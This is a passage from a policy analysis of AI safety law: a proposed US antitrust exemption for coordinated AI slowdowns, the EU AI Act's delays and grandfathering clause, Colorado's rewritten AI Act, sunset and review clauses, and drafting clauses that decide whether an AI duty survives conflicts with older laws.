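Members of Congress had started work on an exemption before Amodei's essay. Representative Latta's June amendment included one (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the fullest version in July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its House counterpart attracted five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

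The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or help one another to deal with listed security risks, which include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and AI that improves itself. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if the companies first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. The exemption would extend to state antitrust laws consistent with the federal ones, because the bill borrows its definition of antitrust law from a 2015 cybersecurity statute.

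The drafters tried to keep cartels out. The companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose. The attorney general could stop an agreement by showing it would probably increase overall risk, for instance by letting a more reckless competitor take the lead.

The bill leaves three gaps. First, the companies must notify the department but need not wait for an answer, and nothing limits how long a pause may last. Second, the bill's statement that it does not permit price-fixing, market-sharing or boycotts applies only to the half on information-sharing, so only the test of purpose would rule out joint delays that serve those ends. Third, the notices would be secret. Subscribers could still sue over a delay that fell outside the exemption, but they might never learn that the companies had agreed to it.

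An antitrust exemption was unlikely despite support in Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would support one for the most powerful companies in history. When the companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

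These suspicions have a basis in past cases where companies had a public-spirited reason to work together. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep a competitor's plastic wiring pipe out of the association's code.

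The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, and 1,224 people at the leading laboratories signed it, according to the commentator thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its main request was broader than an exemption. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). If governments set the pace, the companies need not agree on one among themselves. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution for this reason. If the law required developers to stop at a defined danger threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

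### Which kind of fix works best?

The fixes differ in who decides that the work is legitimate, and when.

| Fix | Example | Certainty for those doing the work | Risk of abuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Express permission | Article 4a | Fairly high, though each company judges for itself whether it meets the conditions | Moderate, because a company could misuse the data before anyone checks |
| Defence | "Without right" | Low, because a court decides after the event and national laws differ | Low, because the accused has to justify the work |
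| Exemption | The Schiff–Banks bill | Moderate, because companies may still have to prove their purpose at trial | High, because the companies gain from slower competition |
| Regulator's clearance | Britain's authorised testers, or a Justice Department letter | High against the official who gives it, but it may not bind others | Low if the official is careful, though favouritism is possible |

The Justice Department already offers a form of clearance called a business review letter. A company describes a plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. During the COVID-19 pandemic it promised answers within seven days, so it can act quickly. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured these letters for AI safety work. But a letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. An official who suspects the companies' motives,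 as Ferguson does, may also refuse to issue one.

Bias testing suits an express permission, because thousands of organisations need to do it and no regulator could approve each test. Testing for abuse images suits advance clearance, because few organisations need to do it, a leak would be terrible, and nobody should have to wait for a trial to find out whether the work was a crime. For this testing, Britain's plan is better than the EU's defence.

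Joint slowdowns are the hardest case, because the companies that would use an antitrust exemption would also profit from abusing it. A law requiring companies to stop at a defined threshold would be the most certain fix and the hardest to exploit. If Congress prefers an exemption, it could require companies to get the Justice Department's approval first and renew it every few months. It could also have the department publish each agreement, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

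## Do expiry dates, reviews and delays protect safety rules?

A date in the statute can stop an AI safety duty from applying. A legislature may postpone the duty, let it expire, or exempt every system that was on sale before the duty took effect. A review clause also sets a date, but the duty continues unchanged after it passes.

The four clauses differ most in what happens if the legislature does nothing.

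| Clause | The AI duty, if the legislature does nothing | Effect on older law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | Ends on the set date | Older laws that the AI law had overridden apply in full again, but laws that it had repealed usually stay repealed |
| Review clause | Continues | None, unless the legislature acts on the findings |
| Delayed start | Begins on the set date | Older law governs alone until then, and any conflict starts on that date |
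| Grandfathering clause | Never reaches the exempt systems | Older law goes on governing those systems alone, while new ones must satisfy both |

Opponents of a duty with an expiry date only have to block its renewal, while opponents of a duty with a delayed start have to win a vote to stop it. In the EU and Colorado, opponents largely won such votes before the duties began.

### The EU's postponement

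Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments delayed the duties for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. These uses include software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). The amendments also delayed the duties for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

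The European Parliament and Council of the European Union said they postponed the date because the technical standards and guidance that help companies comply were not ready, and governments had been slow to set up the national authorities. In their view, keeping the old date would have raised costs by more than was justified.

The European Commission proposed that the Annex III duties start six months after it confirmed that enough standards and other support existed, and in December 2027 at the latest, according to its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for and don't depend on the Commission's judgment of its own readiness.

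The official reasons for the delay were late guidance and understaffed authorities. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine civil society groups argued that the remedy was to supply the guidance and the staff. They also warned that "implementation becomes a de facto second legislative arena" if powerful companies can reopen a law before it applies. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Commission presented no proper assessment of the effect on fundamental rights and mainly invited private companies to its preparatory meetings.

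The standards were late, so a company that tried to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess at some of the details. But the Commission and the national governments caused much of the delay, and the people it harms had no part in it. The EU could have started the duties on time and waived fines for a year for companies that made a serious effort to comply. Instead, an applicant whom a biased hiring tool rejects in early 2027 can rely only on older equality and data protection law, which prohibits the discrimination but doesn't require the logs that might prove it.

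### Systems already on sale

The postponement matters more because of a grandfathering clause, Article 111(2). The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market or in use before the new start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the 2026 preamble, the exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling others "without any additional obligations" as long as the design stays the same.

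Suppose a company makes software that ranks job applicants:

1. In November 2027 it sells the first licence to a single employer.
2. From 2028 to 2035 it sells the same model to 500 more employers. It never has to examine its training data for bias under the AI Act, build in logs or pass the Act's assessment. The employers also escape the Act's duties for deployers, because the exemption covers all "operators".
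3. A competitor launches a similar product in January 2028 and must meet every requirement before its first sale.
4. In 2036 the first company replaces the part of the software that does the ranking. That is a significant change, so the product loses its exemption.

Many changes would be harder to classify. The regulation doesn't define a significant change in design, and it is unclear whether retraining the same software on new data would count. This uncertainty gives providers a reason not to fix faulty tools. If the company finds in 2029 that its tool marks down women, retraining it might trigger the full set of duties, while leaving it unchanged has no consequences under the AI Act. Employers who use the tool could still face discrimination claims under older law.

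EDRi and ECNL predict that providers will hurry non-compliant systems onto the market before December 2027. A single sale is enough to put a system on the market, so this would take little effort.

American air pollution law shows how long such an exemption can last. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission limits for new and modified power plants but not for unchanged ones, which many lawmakers expected to close. Utilities kept many of the old plants running for decades, and from 1999 the federal government sued several companies for rebuilding plants without meeting the limits for modified ones. AI products change much faster than boilers, so most exemptions for hiring tools should end sooner, though a provider can still keep its exemption by leaving a product that sells well unchanged.

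Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. If the police force in the running example were in the EU and bought a face-matching model that was on sale before December 2027, the approval rule for searches of recorded footage might not bind it until that date in 2030. The ban on live use has no such exemption. Private employers, banks and insurers have no final date, and the official reasons don't explain why they need an open-ended exemption when police forces don't.

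### What the EU's reviews can find

Article 112 of the AI Act requires a series of reviews. The 2026 amendments delayed the start of the high-risk duties but not the reviews, so the early reviews will have little to examine. The subjects and dates below come from the European Commission's *Article 112*, which reproduces the text.

| Review due | Subject | How long the high-risk duties will have applied |
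| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year | The banned practices and the uses in Annex III | Not at all before December 2027 |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | The broad fields in Annex III, the transparency rules and supervision | 8 months for Annex III uses, none for products |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, in a public report | 20 months for Annex III uses, 12 for products |
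| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement | 44 months for Annex III uses, 36 for products |

None of these reviews ends or changes a duty. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", and the Parliament and the Council then decide. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself through delegated acts, but it needs a new law to add a ban.

The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first yearly review, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, and adopted its report on 20 May 2026. It consulted governments and the public and looked through 3,791 incidents in a database that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles largely from news reports. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 per cent deserved closer study. The incidents ran only to May 2025, so even the newest were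 about a year old when the report was published.

Most governments thought it was too early to change the rules because they had barely started to apply. The European Commission agreed on nearly everything, but said there might be one gap, because no ban covered systems that generate child abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent. Negotiators had agreed to ban such systems two weeks earlier.

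EDRi's objection that the new bans should have gone through Article 112 is unconvincing, because the review was only meant to analyse the gap further, and waiting for it would have left the tools legal for longer. The review may still have helped. In March the Commission had told a member of the Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, so lawmakers didn't have to wait for the report.

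Older law also affects what a review can recommend. Under the Commission's method, a harmful practice can be newly banned only if neither Article 5 nor other EU laws cover it. One government suggested banning AI systems designed to create or spread harmful malware. The Commission replied that other EU legislation seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, and put the idea on a list for monitoring. This method avoids duplicate bans, but it works only if someone checks that the older laws are stopping the practice.

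The yearly reviews last as long as the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, which runs for five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, this power renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends.

### Colorado's rewritten Act

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which applied to high-risk systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. The start date then moved from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). In the 2026 session, lawmakers had a "deadline to rewrite" the law, according to Wilson's *These tech regulation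 laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year* (2026).

xAI sued in April, and on the 27th a federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's original AI law (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time.

The Colorado General Assembly's new Act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no clause postponing the 2024 duties again. On a literal reading, those duties took effect on 30 June 2026, although the attorney general, the only official who could enforce them, had said he wouldn't.

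The largest loss under Colorado's SB 189 is the duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes as an affirmative duty to prevent it. SB 189 also removed the requirements for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*.

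| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty, but older anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management and yearly assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Notice that software will influence a decision | Required | Required, though a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
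| Correcting wrong data | Required | Required |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |

The 2026 Act mostly helps people after a decision has gone against them, whereas the 2024 Act also tried to prevent bad decisions. The 2026 Act still offers meaningful protection. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, must look at the original evidence and must not simply defer to the software. Companies must keep records for three years. The Act's strong savings clause leaves existing rights and remedies intact and prevents a company from using compliance with the Act as a defense under another law.

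### How the new Act treats regulated firms

Colorado wrote a separate rule for each regulated sector, and the quality of those rules varies widely:

- *Lenders.* A notice under federal credit law counts as the Colorado notice only if it also satisfies the Colorado requirements.
- *Schools.* They may use their existing procedures for student records, on condition that families can ask for a correction and, where it applies, a reconsideration.
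- *Insurers.* An insurer that is subject to Colorado's earlier law on insurance algorithms automatically complies in its insurance business. That earlier law prohibits unfair discrimination, so insurers keep a duty that most other companies lost.
- *Health care.* Most duties do not apply to hospitals and health plans covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they hire staff. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and more information when software decides who gets financial help.
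- *Medical devices.* The Act's notice, record and review duties do not apply to devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees.

The rule for lenders is the best of these because it compares the contents of the federal notice with Colorado's requirements. The health care exemption is the weakest. HIPAA protects the privacy of medical records, but it does not require a person to reconsider when treatment is refused on software's recommendation. A patient may therefore have fewer rights against an algorithm than a loan applicant does.

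However, Colorado's rewrite removed conditional exemptions that the 2024 Act gave some federally regulated companies, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*. Alston & Bird note that small businesses also lost their exemption.

The new Act has its own sunset clause. Until 1 January 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The end of this grace period should make the law stricter. But the same subsection requires a yearly report on enforcement, starting in January 2028, and that requirement expires too. The legislature will probably receive only two reports, neither covering enforcement after the grace period ends. The legislature also gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the law would take up 0.4 of a full-time job.

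### Temporary permission to scan messages

A sunset clause can also end an exception that makes safety work lawful. The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. In December 2020 a new telecoms code extended it to messaging apps and webmail, and companies that scanned private messages for child abuse images no longer had a clear legal basis for doing so. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, and over the next 18 weeks reports about EU users to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, fell by 58 per cent. Facebook had been by far the largest source of reports, so the fall mostly reflects one company's response to the law.

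In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary regulation that exempted voluntary scanning from the relevant confidentiality rules. Companies still had to follow the GDPR, use the least intrusive technology available and publish reports. The exemption was due to end in August 2024, but lawmakers extended it to 3 April 2026 while they argued over a permanent law that the Commission had proposed in 2022.

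By that day, they had agreed on neither a permanent law nor a further extension. The 2002 directive then applied in full again to private messages, and companies could no longer rely on the exception to scan them. The directive does not cover public posts, so companies could still check those under the GDPR.

For privacy campaigners, who regarded the scanning as mass surveillance, the sunset clause worked, because the older protection returned when lawmakers did not act. For child protection groups, a useful safeguard ended although nobody had decided that it had failed. Keeping the temporary regulation in force until lawmakers voted on its replacement could have spared both sides the sudden change.

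### The American law that keeps expiring

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical signs of cyberattacks with one another and with the federal government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". It protects them from lawsuits over that sharing and from antitrust claims. Congress set it to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025.

It expired on that day, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it in November. It has now lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension, in a stopgap funding bill, runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

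Older laws apply again during each lapse. Sharing a description of a computer virus usually stays legal, but a company loses its protection against privacy suits from customers and collusion complaints from competitors. The Act still protects information that companies shared before the expiry. Industry groups and federal officials warned that a lapse could discourage sharing, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026). That is plausible, but their warning is not a measurement of the effect.

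Few people in the dispute want the cyber information-sharing law to end. Business groups are asking for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*), and the White House has also called for a lasting solution. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The expiry date was supposed to make Congress reconsider the law, but it has given one senator a way to bargain for a speech provision.

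### Forty years of sunset reviews

Colorado also passed the first general sunset law in the United States, in 1976. Under such a law, state agencies and boards end on a set date unless the legislature renews them, usually after a review. Some 35 states passed similar laws within about five years.

Common Cause, a citizens' group, surveyed the results of sunset laws in *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982). Legislatures had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies. They ended about one in five, many of them minor boards, changed almost a third, and renewed fewer than half with little or no change. But Common Cause had campaigned for sunset laws, and the survey had no comparison group to show how many agencies would have closed or changed without the laws.

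Later evidence is less favourable. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey, in *Public Administration Review*, found that about a dozen states had already repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time and often saved little money. Occupational licensing was a common target of these reviews, but in 2015 Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years of a state ending the licensing of an occupation.

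Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff. Since 1977, more than 500 reviews have led its legislature to abolish about 40 agencies and merge about 50 more. Most of the benefit has come from changes to agencies that survived, because the threat of expiry forces a vote on reform bills that might otherwise never reach the floor.

These studies cover agencies and licensing boards, so their findings may not apply to AI safety duties. Licensing boards tend to survive because the people they license lobby to keep competitors out. Many AI developers would prefer fewer duties, so they would lobby for the duties to expire, which would happen if the legislature did nothing. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons is a closer comparison. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit, the gun industry opposed it, and it expired in September 2004 without a final House vote on renewal.

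## Which drafting choices keep a safety duty in force?

An older law can still override a safety duty that has taken effect and has no expiry date. How often this happens depends heavily on which clause the drafters chose. The police force's face-matching system is an example for comparing the choices.

### Six clauses for one police force

Assume that the AI rule is a statute, that it is newer than the three older acts, and that each conflict takes its hardest form:

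- *Notice.* The AI statute requires a sign at every camera, while the police powers act allows covert surveillance with a judge's approval.
- *Retention.* The AI statute requires the force to keep logs for six months, and each log contains the faces that the system matched. The surveillance records act orders the force to destroy such records after thirty days.
- *Supplier.* The AI statute forbids the city to buy a system that cannot produce the logs. The purchasing act requires the city to accept the cheapest bid that meets its specification, and whoever wrote the specification forgot about logs.

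The ban on buying is an addition to the example, because without it the city could obey both laws.

The results also depend on the wording used here. The yielding clause and the paramountcy clause cover every other Act, while the savings clause preserves only powers under the police powers act. The higher-protection clause favours the provision that better protects individuals. The deemed-compliance clause treats a force and a city that obey the three older acts as meeting the AI statute's duties on notice, logs and buying. The results also assume that a permission conflicts with a prohibition, as it did for the majority in *Lévis*.

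| Clause in the AI statute | Signs at covert cameras | Logs that contain faces | Supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (silence) | Probably not required | Probably destroyed after 30 days | Probably the cheapest bid |
| Yielding | Not required | Destroyed after 30 days | Cheapest bid, which the force then can't lawfully use |
| Savings | Not required | As under silence | As under silence |
| Paramountcy | Required, so covert matching ends | Kept for six months | Cheapest bid that can produce logs |
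| Higher protection | Probably required | Unclear | Cheapest bid that can produce logs |
| Deemed compliance | Not required if a judge approved | Destroyed after 30 days, or never made | Cheapest bid, which the force may use |

Human review survives under all six, because no older act deals with it.

A statute that yields to every other law does barely worse here than one that doesn't address conflicts, since the default rules already favour older and more specific laws. The yielding clause mainly makes that outcome more certain and extends it to more kinds of law. Ontario's, for instance, also gives way to ordinary regulations. Without a clause, the result for logs is the most doubtful, because the AI statute is newer and just as specific. But in *Flint Ridge* and *Home Builders* a broad new duty gave way to an older requirement that left the agency no choice, and the thirty-day rule is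 that kind of requirement.

Under the yielding clause, the city ends up with a system it can't use. The purchasing act requires it to buy the cheapest system, but no older act requires the force to switch that system on. The duty to make logs still applies, because an order to destroy them after thirty days doesn't conflict with it. The cheapest system can't meet that duty.

The deemed-compliance clause is worse, although it looks like the most reasonable of the six. The surveillance records act sets out when the force must destroy records but doesn't require it to create any, so a force that makes no logs complies with that act. The AI statute then treats the force as having kept its logs. Texas has an even looser clause for public borrowing. According to Counsel Stack's *§ 1431.013 — Conflict with Other Laws*, a public body that finds a conflict with another statute "may act under either".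 That is harmless when both laws are about how to issue bonds, but a police force with the same choice would pick whichever law required less.

The savings clause changes only the notice result. The force might argue that a legislature that protected one older act must also have meant to protect the other two, and a resident might argue that it meant to protect only that one. Neither inference is strong, so the default rules decide the rest.

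A higher-protection test settles the conflict over the supplier, because a rule about cheap bids protects taxpayers' money and does nothing for the people on camera. It probably settles the conflict over notice too, although the police would argue that covert cameras protect victims of crime. It can't settle the conflict over the logs, because keeping them protects some people and destroying them protects others.

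Only the paramountcy clause keeps all three duties in force. It would also end covert face matching, even in a kidnapping case where a judge had approved it. That is probably a mistake by the drafters, who may have been thinking of cameras in shopping streets.

### What a paramountcy clause costs

A clause that overrides every other Act also overrides Acts its drafters never read. Suppose a fourth act orders police to erase images of children within a day. The six-month rule would displace it, even if nobody intended that. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, a column on Californian lawmaking, explains that drafters still write "notwithstanding any other provision of law" because listing every affected statute takes too long and they are afraid of missing one. It warns that the phrase can shut out a statute that ought to apply. A court might still apply the children's act, because judges can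 read the phrase differently in different contexts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*. That flexibility also makes the clause less reliable for protecting the AI duty.

A broad clause can also be too weak. Alberta's access-to-information law let its commissioner demand records despite "any privilege of the law of evidence". In 2016 the Supreme Court of Canada held that these words did not cover the confidentiality of legal advice, because the legislature had not mentioned it clearly enough. General wording may therefore override minor statutes that nobody defended in court without overriding the protections that judges care about most.

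A paramountcy clause makes one Act prevail over others, but a later legislature can override it by saying so, as Ontario's did with the Human Rights Code. British Columbia's information and privacy Act has the same exception, prevailing "unless the other Act expressly provides" otherwise (Government of British Columbia, *Section 79*).

Whether having to declare an override deters a legislature depends on how much voters care. The Canadian constitution has a comparable clause, which lets legislatures pass laws despite certain Charter rights. Adams and Bower (2023) point out that the federal Parliament has never used it, while Quebec, Ontario and Saskatchewan have recently used it or publicly considered doing so. If some governments will openly override freedom of expression, writing "despite the AI Act" in a police bill is unlikely to cause them much trouble.

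Two paramountcy clauses can also conflict. Texas has the same sentence, ending "this subchapter controls", in two separate parts of its law on public borrowing, as Public.Law's *Tex. Gov't Code Section 1509.214* and LegalFix's *Section 1207.035. Conflict or Inconsistency With Other Laws* show. If both parts covered one bond and disagreed, each would have priority over the other on its own terms, and a judge would have to fall back on the default rules. Those tend to favour the more specific law, as in a dispute over a city's mineral lease in the Texas Attorney General's *Rules Of Construction*, an index of legal opinions. A more specific clause can avoid this problem. In *JC-0137*, Cornyn, then the state's attorney general, concluded that an express statement that one bill prevails over similar bills of the same session displaces the default rules. An AI statute with a general clause would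 need such a statement if a police bill with its own general clause passed in the same year.

Finally, legislators may refuse to pass a clause that overrides unnamed laws, because it gives everyone who relies on any older law a reason to oppose it. The US Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws is an extreme example. But legislators have accepted broad priority for narrower safety laws. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Part II of the Canada Labour Code, which covers workplace safety, takes precedence over other legislation in its field (openparliament.ca, 2007).

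### What professional drafters advise

The lawyers who write bills for a living mostly dislike the general clause. Under the Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel's *Utah Legislative Drafting Manual and Style Guide* (2025), a drafter should not use "notwithstanding" unless it refers to a specific provision. It is better to rewrite the new section so that no conflict arises, or to name the section to which it makes an exception. A statement that the section overrides all conflicting ones is acceptable only if the drafter cannot identify them. (The manual also bans every form of the word "deem", so Utah would need another name for deemed compliance.)

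In New Zealand, the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *How new legislation relates to the existing law* tells officials to find the related older laws before much drafting has happened. Where a conflict is unavoidable or deliberate, the new law should make clear which provision prevails or how the two work together. Leaving a conflict unaddressed is therefore a drafting fault, but a common one. The committee's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) lists conflicts with existing legislation among the problems its advisers kept seeing, and adds that none of these would surprise anyone in the field. Department of Justice Canada's *Alternatives to "notwithstanding"* gives federal drafters similar advice and tells them to write "despite" instead of "notwithstanding."

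The Texas Legislative Council's *Drafting Manual* (2025) gives the most detailed advice on when to change the older law itself. Its tests fit the police force's three older acts well. The sample amendments below are invented.

| Older act | Texas advice that fits | Sample amendment to the older act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance records act | Amend the old law directly if the new one makes an important change to how it works | "The thirty-day limit does not apply to a log under the AI Act, which police must destroy after six months." |
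| Police powers act | Put a simple exception in the law that it qualifies | "A judge may approve covert face matching without signs for up to 30 days." |
| Purchasing act | If the effect on the old law is a side effect, add a "conforming" amendment that explains how the two fit | "A bid qualifies only if the system can meet the AI Act." |

The manual's main rule of thumb is to put new law where an interested person would look for it. The clerk who deletes footage consults the surveillance records act and may never have opened the AI statute. That clerk will see an exception in the records act, but a paramountcy clause in the AI statute has no practical effect until somebody notices the conflict. Congressional Research Service (2008) notes that a federal bill changes the words of an existing law only if Congress frames it as an amendment to those words. Otherwise the old text stays on the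 books and still looks valid.

Courts vary in how much attention they pay to this advice. Hart, in the *Yale Law Journal*, counts 37 American states that publish drafting manuals and finds that some state courts use them to interpret statutes. Dedelli (2021) complains in *Legislative Drafting in Statutory Interpretation* that Canadian judges have seldom drawn on drafting conventions.

### Measures that don't need a prevailing clause

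#### Naming the older laws

Australia's *Acts and Instruments (Framework Reform) Act 2015* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2015) overhauled how the country makes and publishes its laws. One short section gives effect to a set of schedules. The table of contents on the Federal Register of Legislation (2015) shows that these schedules repeal three old Acts, one from 1905, and amend a long list of others, from the Defence Act 1903 to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Act 1975. Readers of the Defence Act today see the change in its own text. The main law that the 2015 Act rewrote is still in use under a new name, the Legislation Act 2003, according to a handbook from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2024).

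This was an easy subject, because hardly anyone fights over the publication of statutes. A schedule also covers only the laws that somebody found.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 addresses that second problem. It amended the Public Records Act 1958 and the Data Protection Act 1998 by name. It gives way to any other enactment that forbids disclosure, but section 75 lets ministers repeal or relax older prohibitions by order when they find them. In 2004 ministers used this power on several old secrecy provisions, including one in the Factories Act 1961. Many others remain because nothing obliges ministers to act. Naming laws also didn't make the whole Act clear. In its *Independent Freedom of Information Commission Report*, the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information judged parts of the Act "insufficiently clear", partly because Parliament had amended it so much during its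 passage.

An AI statute could copy section 75 to deal with record-keeping rules like the thirty-day limit. It should let ministers remove only obstacles to a safety duty, because a wider power would also let them weaken the privacy laws.

#### Publishing each override

Suppose the AI statute yields to older laws, but the police force must publish a notice each time it drops a duty because of one, naming the provision and giving its reasons. The logs would still be deleted after thirty days, but the legislature would know and could amend the records act.

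New Zealand does something similar for bills. Under its Bill of Rights Act 1990, the Attorney-General must tell Parliament when a bill appears inconsistent with protected rights (Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, 2023). In 2010 the Attorney-General reported that a bill taking the vote from all sentenced prisoners was unjustified. This did not stop Parliament from passing the bill. The High Court declared the law inconsistent with the right to vote in 2015, and in 2020, after about ten years, Parliament gave the vote back to prisoners serving less than three years. It is hard to know how much the 2010 report contributed to that change.

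Requiring a public body to explain why it dropped a safety duty might work better with a police force than with a parliament, because a force that dropped the duty for convenience has more to lose by explaining its decision.

#### An equivalence test with an independent judge

EU data protection law allows personal data to flow freely to a country outside the EU only if the European Commission finds that country's protection adequate. The Commission approved an arrangement for American companies in 2000. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck the approval down. It held that "adequate" means essentially equivalent to EU protection. The Commission approved a replacement in 2016, and the court struck that down in 2020. In September 2025 a lower EU court upheld a third arrangement.

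The Commission wanted trade with the United States to continue, and it twice found equivalence where the judges did not. This is a reason to worry about the EU AI Act's new equivalence test for product law, which the Commission also applies first. The court did overturn the first approval, but only after companies had relied on it for fifteen years. An AI statute could shorten that delay by having an independent body compare the laws before compliance with the older one counts as compliance with the new one. In the face-matching example, that body would only have to check whether the surveillance records act requires any logs.

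#### Remedies

A safety duty does little if nobody can enforce it, even if it survives every conflict with other laws. The Texas manual suggests encouraging private lawsuits through higher damages, payment of lawyers' fees and presumptions in the claimant's favour. In its sample text, a landlord who cuts off a tenant's utilities owes a day's rent for each day of the cutoff, and the court presumes that the landlord did it if the landlord controls the supply. An AI statute could likewise presume that nobody reviewed a face match if the police force can't produce the log. That would give the force its own reason to ask for a change to the thirty-day rule.

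Illinois lets people sue companies that mishandle their biometric data. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, they can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over face recognition in photographs. The size of the potential awards led legislators to limit each person to a single recovery after the state's highest court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. The Act exempts government agencies, so residents could not use it to sue the police. It still affected police indirectly, because Clearview AI agreed in a 2022 settlement of an Illinois case not to sell to the state's police for five years.

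Regulators also need express powers. Newfoundland and Labrador's information commissioner wanted to check whether records that a minister had withheld were confidential legal advice, but the minister refused and went to court, as Mondaq recounts. In September 2023 the province's Court of Appeal held that the access to information Act lacked the "sufficiently clear, explicit and unequivocal" words needed to give the commissioner that power, and the commissioner asked the government to restore it (Organ (2023), in *The province's privacy commissioner wants government to bring back the office authority*). The Act's compulsory five-yearly review could revisit this. It began in 2026 and should report at the end of January 2027, according to Davidson (2026), in *N.L. picks lawyer to review privacy, access to information legislation*.

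The ruling matters for conflicts between laws because an agency's own lawyers settle most of them. If a regulator asks why the face-matching logs are missing, the real reason may be in a confidential legal opinion. A duty to publish reasons avoids a dispute over access to that opinion.

### Proposals for AI laws

Tessono and colleagues suggested, among other changes, deleting section 14, the yielding clause in Ontario's AI Act. This would move the police force from the yielding row of the table to the silence row, where the results are nearly the same. Amending the records and purchasing rules by name would protect the AI duties better.

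Deleting section 13, which keeps every decision valid despite a breach, would do more. The risk that a late form would then lead Canadian courts to overturn thousands of sound decisions is modest, because they already have discretion to leave a decision standing when the error made no difference.

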